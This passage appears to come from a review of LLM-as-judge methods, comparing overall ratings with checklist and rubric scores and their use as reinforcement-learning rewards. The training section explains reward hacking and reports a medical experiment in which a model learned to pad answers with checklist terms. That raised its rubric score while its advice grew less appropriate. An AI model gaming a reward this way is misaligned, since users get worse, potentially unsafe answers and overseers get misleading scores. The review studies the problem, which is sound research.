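Human ratings of legal answers let us compare both kinds of judge with both kinds of human score. Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, worked with 224 legal questions whose reference answers separate required information from merely helpful information. Their claim-based judge splits the answer to measure precision and the required part of the reference to measure recall. It then combines the two in a score called F2, which gives recall more weight:

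F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

For the library answer, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, F2 is about 0.71.

Four legal experts rated answers from 0 to 4 overall and scored a separate set of answers for precision and recall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did both tasks as the judge. The Pearson correlations were:

| | Experts' overall rating | Experts' F2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating | 0.59 | 0.35 |
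| Judge's F2 | 0.46 | 0.78 |

The claim-based judge agrees much better with experts when the target is the experts' own claim-based score, but the judge's overall rating is closer when the target is the experts' overall rating. The paper's abstract compares 0.78 with 0.35 and concludes, without this distinction, that the claim-based judge agrees much better with experts. The two columns come from different answers (GPT-4o's answers to all the questions on the left, five models' answers to 20 questions on the right), so only comparisons within a column are safe. Only one expert scored each answer, so it is unclear how well the experts would have agreed with one another.

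Yu and colleagues report precision and recall separately too, alongside three existing methods that used the same model:

| Method | Correlation with experts on precision | Correlation with experts on recall |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues' judge | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| GPTScore | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| G-Eval | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| RAGChecker | 0.62 | 0.39 |

GPTScore and G-Eval score named qualities without building a list of required facts for each question. On precision, they agreed with the experts about as well as the new judge, which split the answer into claims. The new judge did better on recall, where it split the reference. This fits the ASQA results, in which splitting the reference helped but splitting the answer didn't.

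RAGChecker also splits both texts into claims, but it did worst on recall. Yu and colleagues point out that it treats every claim as equally important, while their judge checks only for the required information. The experts scored recall by checking whether answers met criteria. If the judge used the same criteria, the 0.80 partly reflects a shared list of what a complete answer should contain.

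## Chat answers: checklists, learned weights and the case for separate scores

Most requests to a chatbot have no reference answer that a judge could split into claims. Developers often have a language model write a checklist for each request instead. For a question about the height of Mount Everest, one item might be whether the answer gives 8,849 meters. Researchers have tested whether such checklists make a judge's verdicts agree more with people's. They have also tested whether criterion scores predict people's overall ratings better when the weight of each criterion is learned.

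### A checklist always, never or only when in doubt

In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested eight judges with no checklist, with a checklist every time, and with a checklist only when the judge's repeated verdicts disagreed. The judges were GPT-4o and seven open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o wrote the checklists using six methods. One method asked it for questions that anticipate the right answer, and another had it criticize and rewrite its first draft.

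The texts came from LLMBar and InFoBench. LLMBar has 885 pairs of answers, each with a human verdict on which is better. InFoBench supplied the same 250 rated answers that Huynh and colleagues used, but GPT-4o's checklists replaced the human-written questions. Each judge gave ten verdicts on every pair or answer. In the selective condition, it used the checklist only if those verdicts varied by more than a set amount.

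The judge always gave the final verdict itself. With a checklist, it answered "yes", "no" or "n/a" to each question before choosing the better answer or giving a score, while without one it explained its reasoning first. The experiment therefore compares two ways of reaching an overall rating. It can't show whether counting the yes answers would have matched human judgments better.

On the pairs, six of the eight judges (all but GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 7B) were less accurate without a checklist than with any of the six types. If all seven options were equally good, only about one judge in seven would do worst without a checklist. The gains were modest, however, and Furuhashi and colleagues describe those for the small judges as slight.

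Selective use made a significant difference in 20 of 48 cases on the pairs (eight judges times six types of checklist). These cases were concentrated in a few judges:

| Judge | Types of checklist with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 of 6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 3 of 6 |
| The other four | 0 of 6 each |

The paper doesn't specify whether these tests compare selective checklist use against using no checklist or against always using one, so selective use may not have beaten both in all 20 cases.

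When the judges scored single answers, selective use made no significant difference in any of the 48 cases. This may partly be because a gain would be harder to detect on InFoBench, which has fewer than a third as many items as LLMBar and noisier human scores. LLMBar's annotators agreed on more than 90% of pairs, while the InFoBench experts' overall scores correlated at only 0.353 on the easier instructions and 0.519 on the harder ones.

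Furuhashi and colleagues also removed checklist questions one at a time to see which helped Qwen2.5 7B agree with people. In checklists that had made agreement worse, about 40% of the questions were harmful by this test. But when the researchers read the most harmful questions, they judged more than 85% of them reasonable. The helpful and harmful labels also look unstable. For a request to make an email more professional, the same two questions, about the subject line and the tone, counted as helpful in one checklist and harmful in another.

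Furuhashi and colleagues take the harmful but reasonable questions as a sign that human ratings are inconsistent. The judge may instead be giving these questions too much or too little weight in its verdict. If so, a formula with weights fitted to human ratings might help.

### Learning how each person rates

Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Rubric*, trained such a formula on conversations between people and an IT help chatbot. Their method has four steps:

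1. People and the judge answer the same nine questions about a conversation. Eight are about criteria such as naturalness, citations and conciseness, and one is about how satisfied the user would be overall, from 1 to 4.
2. The judge answers each question in a separate call. The researchers record the probability it assigns to every possible answer, such as 10% for a 1, 20% for a 2, 50% for a 3 and 20% for a 4.
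3. A small neural network takes the probabilities for all nine questions and predicts how a particular person would rate the conversation overall. Some of its weights apply to everyone and others to one person, so it can learn that one rater rarely gives a 4 and another cares a lot about citations.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that the network gives high probability to the answers people actually gave. It starts with all nine questions and finishes with the overall rating alone.

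The method dates from 2024 and the judge was GPT-3.5, so the absolute figures are mainly of historical interest. The network learned from 741 human ratings of simulated conversations. The researchers then tested it on 223 real ones, each rated by the person who had taken part in it. The error below is the square root of the average squared gap between the predicted and actual overall rating:

| Prediction | Error | Correlation with people |
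|---|---|---|
| Judge's most probable overall rating | 1.186 | 0.106 |
| Judge's overall rating, weighted by probability | 0.901 | 0.143 |
| The average training rating, every time | 0.82 | – |
| Overall question only, with a trained network | 0.784 | 0.211 |
| All nine questions, with a trained network | 0.422 | 0.350 |

The judge's raw overall ratings were less accurate than always predicting the average. A fairer baseline for the full method is the network trained on the same human ratings but given only the judge's answer to the overall question. Compared with that baseline, adding the eight other questions still reduced the error from 0.784 to 0.422.

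However, that reduction in error looks too large given the correlations. On the simulated conversations, the full method had an error of 0.396 and a correlation of 0.401, while predicting the average gave an error of 0.82. With a correlation of 0.401, the error should be at least about 0.82 × √(1 − 0.401²), or 0.75. The correlations are therefore a safer guide. They also favor the nine questions, but the predictions are still poor.

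The network also depended heavily on the question about whether the chatbot cited sources. Without it, the correlation fell from 0.350 to 0.075, lower than with the overall question alone. Leaving out the overall question also lowered the correlation, to 0.287.

The judge's criterion scores probably limited the correlation most. When the network also received each person's own answers to the eight criterion questions, the correlation rose to 0.717. Even then, about half of the variation in overall ratings remained unexplained. Some of that may come from people rating inconsistently, but it also fits Sadler's argument that a list of criteria leaves out things that matter.

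### Giving the overall verdict the same training

A newer experiment gave both designs access to the same labels. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 sources. Each judge chose an overall winner and, in separate calls, decided which answer had more of each of 87 qualities, such as clarity, correctness and detail. The researchers then fitted this formula:

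probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇))

Each d records which answer the judge thought had more of a quality, and its weight w reflects how much that quality counts. The constant b allows for a general leaning toward one side. Cao and colleagues fitted the weights separately for each source on three-quarters of its labeled pairs and tested them on the rest.

On average, the judges' own verdicts agreed with the labels 66.48% of the time and the weighted comparisons 71.97%, and agreement rose for all 21 judges. Part of this gain comes from one source, RM-Bench, where clear differences in style made the labels easy to predict. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 3.99 percentage points. The labels were human choices in nine of the 17 sources and came from AI models or benchmark designers in the rest.

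Cao and colleagues also fine-tuned four judges, which means training the model itself, to predict the labels directly. In another comparison, they picked the six qualities with the largest weights and listed them in the prompt for an overall verdict. They then compared that verdict with a weighted sum of the same six. The table shows the percentage of test pairs on which each method matched the label:

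| Method | Qwen3.5 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 27B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 63.79 | 66.74 | 70.79 | 66.91 |
| Overall verdict, fine-tuned on 256 labels per source | 65.70 | 66.43 | 70.96 | 64.81 |
| 87 qualities, weights from 256 labels per source | 67.78 | 70.80 | 72.46 | 70.16 |
| Overall verdict, fine-tuned on all training labels | 72.94 | 73.50 | 75.65 | 68.48 |
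| 87 qualities, weights from all training labels | 69.49 | 71.58 | 74.29 | 72.04 |
| Overall verdict with six qualities listed | 66.83 | 68.14 | 73.33 | 68.07 |
| The same six qualities, learned weights | 68.58 | 70.94 | 73.26 | 70.69 |

With 256 labels per source, the separate comparisons did better for all four judges. With all the training labels, about 2,000 per source on average, the fine-tuned overall verdict did better for three of the four. Separate scores therefore seem most useful when human labels are scarce. With more labels, a fine-tuned judge may learn things a weighted sum can't represent, such as that a quality matters only for some requests.

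Listing the six qualities in the prompt improved all four judges' verdicts, by 1.2 to 3.0 points. The learned weights did better than the list for three judges and almost as well for the fourth. This comparison favors the weights somewhat, because the prompt didn't say how much each quality counted. Using all 87 qualities instead of six added at most 1.4 points.

Learned weights may not carry over to other data. Preferred answers tended to be wordier in the Nectar data but less wordy in PPE Best-of-K, so a weight for wordiness learned from Nectar would push verdicts in the wrong direction on PPE Best-of-K.

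### Weights without human ratings

A developer with no human ratings can weight every checklist question equally. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) tested this on 100 pairs of answers from the benchmark RewardBench. GPT-5 applied the checklist to each answer, and the score was the share of questions it marked yes. The preferred answer scored higher in 75 pairs and lower in 10, and the two tied in 15. Counting ties as half gives an accuracy of 82.5%. GPT-5 was not asked for an overall rating of the same answers, so the test doesn't show whether the checklist did better than one.

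Another option is to have a language model set the weights. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) show why this might help by comparing two answers to a question about the capital of France. One correctly says Paris, and the other is wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing. A checklist that covers only correctness, headings and friendly closings, and weights them equally, gives the wrong answer 2/3 and the correct one 1/3.

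Their method has a model compare the criteria in pairs and decide which matters more for the request. The more important criterion should get a fixed multiple of the other's weight, say three times. If the model judges correctness more important than the heading and the closing, and those two equally important, the weights are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The correct answer now wins by 0.6 to 0.4. The model's comparisons can contradict one another, for example when it ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. The method then has the model reconsider, and calculates compromise weights from the main eigenvector of the table of comparisons.

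On six benchmarks, scoring with equal weights identified the preferred answer 58% to 81% of the time. The pairwise method improved this by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, but Yang and colleagues chose some of its settings separately for each benchmark, which probably inflates the improvement slightly. When they asked the model to assign all the weights at once, accuracy changed by less than a percentage point in either direction.

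Equal weights were therefore not much worse than learned weights, much as Dawes found when predicting outcomes from a few numbers. The main comparison doesn't include a judge's overall rating, so it supports choosing weights carefully but not choosing criterion scores over an overall rating.

### When separate scores agree better than their sum

The experiments with learned weights all aim to predict one overall verdict. A like-with-like comparison can also favor separate scores. Nikishina, Anwar and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Comparative Question Answering Evaluation Benchmark*, studied answers to questions such as whether Nike sneakers are better than Adidas. They wrote 15 criteria worth up to 19 points in total, including whether the answer makes a clear final choice. Six judges scored the answers, and people scored 367 of them. Agreement with people was:

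| Judge | Alpha, separate scores | Alpha, total | Spearman, separate scores | Spearman, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Mixtral | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

All six judges agreed better with people on the separate scores than on the total, by either measure. But the total was the sum of the 15 scores, not an overall rating from the judge. The researchers first asked the models for a total as well, but dropped this because it usually didn't match the sum. The result therefore doesn't show how well a directly requested overall rating would have agreed with people.

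The way agreement was calculated also favors the separate scores. Nikishina and colleagues put the scores for all criteria and all answers into one long list before measuring agreement. Suppose almost every answer makes a clear choice and almost none puts its arguments in a sensible order. A judge that gives nearly every answer the point for the choice and almost none the point for the order would agree closely with people, even if it couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one. Using totals removes this advantage because only whole answers are compared.

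Generous scoring is another likely cause. People, who scored only a sample of GPT-4's answers, gave them an average of 15.96 points, while the six judges' averages ranged from 16.64 to 18.69. A judge that scores a tenth of a point too high on each of the 15 criteria ends up 1.5 points too high in total. Llama 3 70B's alpha fell from 0.61 to 0.47, but its Spearman correlation fell only from 0.76 to 0.72, so much of the drop in alpha probably comes from scoring too high.

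Human raters, by contrast, agreed with each other more on the total than on the separate scores. On 123 answers that two people scored, alpha was 0.75 for the total and 0.71 for the separate scores. This is probably because a judge's errors mostly go in one direction, so they cancel less when summed than the differences between two people do.

Cao and colleagues also found that, across their full collection, pairs of judges agreed on 88.2% of single-quality comparisons but only 74.0% of overall winners. The gap was even larger among seven people, at 92.3% against 62.1%, but they compared only 23 pairs of answers, and the researchers had chosen most of these because the judges disagreed about the winner. Agreement was much lower than average on some important qualities. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time on which answer was more harmful but only 64.2% of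 the time on which was more factually accurate.

Other work suggests that the choice of criterion matters more than whether the score is overall or separate. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a model's rankings of responses correlated with those of experienced math tutors at 0.707 for overall quality, 0.787 for how caring the response was, 0.541 for usefulness and 0.533 for how human it sounded. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026), rankings of research studies by total checklist score were similar to people's rankings when the checklist kept only items on which people and models had previously agreed. Including items with low agreement made the rankings less stable.

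### Ties, bunching and changing scores

Single ratings have practical weaknesses that are easiest to see when a judge rates one answer at a time. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate two answers to each of 5,000 requests, one that GPT-4 had preferred and one that it had rejected. The judges rated every answer ten times on a scale of 1 to 5 and ten times on a scale of 1 to 10. Each time, they used a different random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices when it writes.

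The ratings often changed with the seed. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40% to 50% of the time. A developer can make the ratings repeatable by having the model always choose its most probable output, but this hides the model's uncertainty.

The ratings also bunched near the top of the scale. Some of the strongest judges gave even the rejected answers an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. This left many ties:

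| Judge and scale | Preferred answer higher | Tied | Preferred answer lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The longer scale reduced ties for both judges, but InternLM ranked many of the previously tied answers in the wrong order. The labels came from GPT-4, so these figures don't measure agreement with people.

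Most of the ties occur because the judge has to write a whole number. Girrbach and colleagues, like Huynh and colleagues, instead used probability-weighted ratings, which also don't depend on the random seed. Across several benchmarks, some with human preferences and some with GPT-4's, these ratings generally matched the preferences at least as often as written ratings from 1 to 10, even when the written ratings' ties were broken at random. An overall rating therefore doesn't have to produce more ties than a sum of criterion scores. Checklists can also produce ties, as they did for 15 of Zhou and Tan's 100 pairs.

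Overall ratings can also depend on which model gives them. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) used three judges to rank 16 chatbots on 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. In one condition, the judge read a checklist and gave an overall rating from 1 to 10. In the other, it answered all the checklist questions in one call, and the score was the share of yes answers.

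When the chatbots were ranked by overall ratings, the two judges that differed most agreed on the rank of only 7 of the 16. Gemini 3 Flash ranked another Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, first, while the other two judges ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 first. When the chatbots were ranked by their share of yes answers, any two judges agreed on the rank of at least 14. They agreed on all 16 after the researchers removed about a third of the questions, but the researchers chose those questions using the same judges' verdicts on the same chatbots, so 14 is the fairer figure.

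The difference is smaller than these counts suggest. Even with overall ratings, the judges' rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.986, so most of the disagreements were between chatbots of nearly equal quality. The researchers did not compare any of the rankings with a human ranking. All three judges used the same checklists, which GPT-5.2 had written after seeing sample answers from itself and Gemini 3 Pro. If those checklists favored certain chatbots, all three judges could have agreed on the same wrong order.

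## Scores used to train models: one rating with the rubric in view against a weighted sum

Developers also use judges' scores to train chatbots by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same request, a judge scores each one, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, compares each score with the group's average. If four answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, training encourages the first, discourages the last and does neither for the other two. The score used in training, called the reward, has to be a single number, so a developer with a rubric must either ask the judge for one overall rating or use a formula to combine its verdicts on the separate criteria.

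A scoring method can agree closely with human raters on ordinary answers and still work poorly as a training reward. Over hundreds of training steps, a model learns to produce whatever raises the reward, including answers that score well only because of the judge's mistakes. Researchers call this reward hacking.

### Explicit and implicit aggregation

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two options on medical and scientific questions. OpenAI models wrote a rubric for each of about 40,000 questions, guided by a reference answer, and labeled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

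In what they call explicit aggregation, the judge gives a verdict on each criterion, and the reward is the usual score for a weighted checklist:

reward = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which earn credit when the answer avoids them. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the same criteria and labels but gives one rating from 1 to 10.

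One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting too fast is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria (the formula and the safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, and their weights add up to 5.3. An answer that meets every criterion except the safe dose gets 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. A judge giving one overall rating can give the same answer a 3 because it lacks a safe dose.

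Gunjal and colleagues tested the trained models on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Implicit aggregation did best overall, though explicit aggregation also beat the untrained model. Compared with training on a 1-to-10 rating given without a rubric, implicit aggregation raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. These are relative gains, so a 31% gain would take a score of 24% to about 31%.

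In a further experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the judge saw when giving its one rating | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| The question and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from the reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

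Part of a rubric's benefit may come from the information it contains about the right answer, since showing the judge only a reference answer added 7.8 points. But a rubric written without the reference answer added 8.1, so spelling out the criteria seems to help too. In another set of training runs, the benefit varied with the judge. A rubric added 4.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.1 with a 14-billion one, 0.8 with a 32-billion one and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini.

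These experiments all use one rating, so they don't explain why implicit aggregation beat the weighted sum. The two methods differ in more than whether the judge or a formula combines the criteria. The weighted sum used yes-or-no verdicts and one set of hand-picked weights, while the overall rating had ten levels and no fixed weights. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that fixed weights are brittle, though easier to interpret.

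### The test against human preferences

*Rubrics as Rewards* also tests agreement with people, but the test doesn't include the weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues took 3,027 HealthBench answers that clinicians had approved and had OpenAI's o3 write a worse version of each, for example by removing a safety warning or replacing specific advice with generalities. They then checked the worse versions by hand. Judges of several sizes rated both versions from 1 to 10, with and without a rubric. Every judge rated the approved answer above the worse one more often with the rubric than without it, and the smallest judges improved most.

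This is evidence that an overall rating improves when the judge can see specific criteria, but not that it agrees with people better than a weighted sum of verdicts on the same criteria. The pairs would also be a weak test of that comparison. The choice between an overall rating and a weighted sum should matter most when the judge has to weigh a strength in one answer against a different strength in the other. That rarely happens in these pairs, because each worse answer is a damaged copy of the better one.

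### Easy criteria that make up for a missed one

In the bicarbonate example, points for easy criteria make up for the missing safe dose, which is the problem Sadler saw in adding up scores. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the effects of training a model on such a reward. The researchers trained Qwen3 4B on medical questions and changed only how the reward combined the verdicts.

Two scores measure the results. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. These separate criteria were not used in training.

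| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped so that all in a group must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one rating from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 |

With the weighted sum, coverage rose but appropriateness fell by more than half, and the model's answers became about four times as long. Told "My baby has a fever", it wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral shouldn't be buried in verbose text. Cutting the answers by 42% barely changed appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain the drop.

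The single rating recovered 10.7 of the 28.1 points lost. With the larger Qwen3 8B, appropriateness was 62.5 before training, 47.6 after training with the single rating and 29.5 after training with the weighted sum. The single rating was therefore a much better reward than the weighted sum, though training on it still made answers less appropriate.

Grouping works by increasing the penalty for a missed criterion. If the formula, the safe dose and the reason for a partial correction form one group in the bicarbonate rubric, an answer without the safe dose loses all 2.7 points for that group. Its score falls from 0.81 to 2.6/5.3, or 0.49.

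A check on the untrained model's answers suggests that the single rating did better because adding terms from the checklist raised it less. The researchers edited answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each reward changed on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points but the single rating by only 1.4, which could be chance. Deleting the key advice lowered the weighted sum by 0.9 points and the single rating by 1.2, about as much as a harmless paraphrase moved them, so the single rating was apparently no better at detecting missing advice.

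The single rating's advantage was smaller outside medicine. In general dialogue, it beat the weighted sum by 5 to 6 points on a similar measure of appropriateness. In science, it led by 3.2, 1.8 and 0.5 points in three training runs, although the weighted sum had lowered the score by about 11 points. Science criteria often require a derivation, so a model can't satisfy them just by mentioning a term.

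A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave all of these scores. On a measure of agreement with HealthBench's physician judgments, it scored 0.62 and the average physician scored 0.65, so it is a reasonable stand-in for a physician. But the experiment compares rewards by the answers models give after training on them, not by how closely the rewards match human ratings.

### Equal weights with unequal influence

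In a weighted sum, a criterion's weight can also differ from its real influence on the reward. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's gain as the judge's average score when an answer meets the criterion minus the judge's average score when it doesn't. The criterion's real influence is its weight times its gain.

Suppose a judge marks "shows the calculation" as met for 95% of answers that show it and 5% of those that don't, a gain of 0.9. It marks "gives a safe dose" as met for 60% of answers with a safe dose and 40% of the others, a gain of 0.2. If showing the calculation is optional and has a weight of 0.3, its influence is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The safe dose has a weight of 1.0 but an influence of only 0.2.

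To see how this affects rankings, Fan and colleagues split the difference in reward between a better and a worse answer into three parts:

difference = B + G + E

B is the difference that would remain if all the gains were equal, G is the effect of unequal gains, and E covers the judge's other errors. With Mistral 7B as the judge, the equally weighted sum ranked 99.00% of pairs correctly when G favored the better answer and 86.44% when G favored the worse one.

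Equalizing the gains, which means dividing each score by its gain, lowered the share of answer groups ranked in exactly the right order from 75.30% to 70.26%, even though the researchers used the correct labels to calculate the gains. Dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's errors. Limiting extreme scores raised the share to 77.22% and also produced a better reward for training. A model trained on the limited scores reached 52.24 on WritingBench, a writing test, compared with 45.83 for the raw scores and 43.32 before training.

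The "right order" here ranks answers by how many criteria they meet. Fan and colleagues didn't ask people which answer was better overall or have the judge give an overall rating. Their result shows that a sum can fail to reflect its own criteria, even when the developer has chosen the right ones. It doesn't show whether a judge giving one overall rating on the same criteria would do better, since that judge may also give too little weight to criteria that are hard to assess.

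### Changing the formula but not the verdicts

Other evidence suggests that the formula for combining criteria hardly matters. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and combined the verdicts in four ways. The simplest was a flat weighted sum, with each criterion weighted from 1 to 5 by importance. The other three grouped related criteria into broader categories, used a different weighting scheme, or did both. The flat sum picked the better of two answers 73.20% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge and 73.00% with Llama 3.1 405B. The alternatives changed accuracy by between −1.67 and +0.27 percentage points.

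This result seems to conflict with *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* because the two studies changed different things. All four of Qian and colleagues' formulas let a good score on one criterion make up for a bad score on another. They did not test groups of criteria that must all be met, or a single overall rating. Changing only the weights in the medical experiment also had little effect on appropriateness (25.3 against 26.0). Adjusting the weights therefore seems to matter less than whether criteria can compensate for one another.

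The answers also differed. A formula's weaknesses may rarely affect scores when answers weren't written to exploit them, but may affect scores more often during training, as the model learns to exploit them. A small difference in accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is therefore weak evidence that two formulas would work equally well as rewards.

### How much one number can teach

A possible drawback of training on a single rating is that a 6 for thirty criteria together doesn't identify which ones the answer failed. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that this makes the credit for each criterion less clear. A weighted sum has the same problem because it also reaches the training algorithm as one number. With thirty equal weights, each criterion accounts for only a thirtieth of that number.

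The researchers address this problem by introducing the criteria gradually. A judge compares a model's stories in pairs on one criterion, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Every 100 steps, the researchers add a criterion, give it half the total weight, and split the rest equally among the earlier ones. With five criteria, the newest has a weight of 1/2 and the others 1/8 each.

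On FictionBench, a short-story test judged by GPT-5.2, Qwen3 4B trained this way beat its untrained version 73.9% of the time. When trained on scores from a judge that saw the whole rubric at once, it won 57.5% of the time. Separate judgments on each criterion did better than one score for all of them, the opposite of the medical result. But Motwani and colleagues also switched from absolute scores to pairwise comparisons and changed the criteria's weights during training, so the gap can't be attributed to dilution alone. On a second writing benchmark, the two methods scored nearly the same, at 80.9 and 80.3.

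The medical experiment tests dilution more directly. When the researchers reduced each rubric to one yes-or-no verdict, about two-thirds of the groups of answers received identical rewards, so the model could learn nothing from those groups. Coverage was 33.5 with the yes-or-no verdict, 34.9 with the 1-to-10 rating and 32.1 with the weighted sum. A yes-or-no verdict can therefore be too coarse, but ten levels seem to have been enough to train on, since the 1-to-10 rating outscored the weighted sum.

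*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) avoids a single score by showing the rubric to the model being trained. With the rubric in its prompt, Qwen2.5 7B's rubric score on medical questions rose from 33% to 78%. Training then teaches the model to answer as if it had the rubric when it doesn't, and no judge has to score each answer. Reinforcement learning with a strong enough judge did better in some settings.

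## Why one rating sometimes matches people better

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a judge's overall ratings might agree with people better than its criterion scores do. Human criterion scores may contain more error, or the judge may be harsh on particular traits; both problems mainly affect like-with-like comparisons. In a common-target comparison, the formula may weight the criteria wrongly, or the list of criteria may leave out something people value. Criteria scored together may also interfere with one another, which could affect either comparison.

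### Noisier human scores for single criteria

A judge can't predict random errors in human ratings. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that comes from real differences between the texts, so scores without random error have a reliability of 1. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the human errors, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(judge reliability × human reliability)

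Psychologists call this loss "attenuation." Suppose a judge's true correlation with people is 0.8 for both overall quality and grammar, and its own reliability is 0.9 for both. If human overall ratings have a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.8), or 0.68. If human grammar scores have a reliability of only 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.54, so the judge looks worse at grammar although it is equally good at both.

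Averaging several raters makes the human reference more reliable. If one rater has a reliability of r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Unreliable human ratings can greatly limit how well a scorer correlates with them. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), one rater's scores for the fluency of second-language speech had a reliability of 0.371, while the average of 80 raters had a reliability of 0.979. Even a perfect scorer's correlation could therefore be at most 0.61 (√0.371) with one rater and 0.99 (√0.979) with the average.

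The same thing probably happened on a smaller scale in the essays Huynh and colleagues used. For prompt 1, the overall reference was the average of two raters' scores, while most trait scores came from one annotator. If every rater had a reliability of 0.6, the two-rater average would have a reliability of 0.75, and a perfect judge could reach a correlation of 0.87 on overall quality but only 0.77 on a trait.

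This also means that a judge can agree with human raters more closely than two raters agree with each other. Two such raters would correlate at only 0.6. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) makes the same point about quadratic weighted kappa. Agreement between two people understates how well a judge could match their average, and more so as the raters become noisier.

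Some results fit this explanation. GPT-4 agreed closely with people on coherence when the human raters agreed almost perfectly with one another. On essay prompt 4, GPT-4o's tau with the human overall score was 0.687 when the two raters agreed and 0.525 when they didn't. On prompt 1, however, tau was almost the same in both cases (0.450 and 0.454). Huynh and colleagues suggest that averaging the two raters' scores may have already removed some of the noise.

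Noise in the human scores explains the results for the chatbot answers less well. The experts agreed with each other more on requirements than on overall quality, so noise should have made the judges agree better with them on requirements. Instead, the judges agreed better with them on overall quality.

Human scores can also be reliable without measuring what a judge measures. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared one judge with two groups of people who had scored the same 1,600 news summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts' scores but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers' scores, although each group's combined scores were reliable. By the attenuation formula, noise could cut a correlation from 0.5 to 0.05 only if the crowd's scores were a hundredth as reliable as the experts'. Making the judge 64 times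 larger didn't close the gap, and the experts' scores predicted the crowd's no better than the judge's did.

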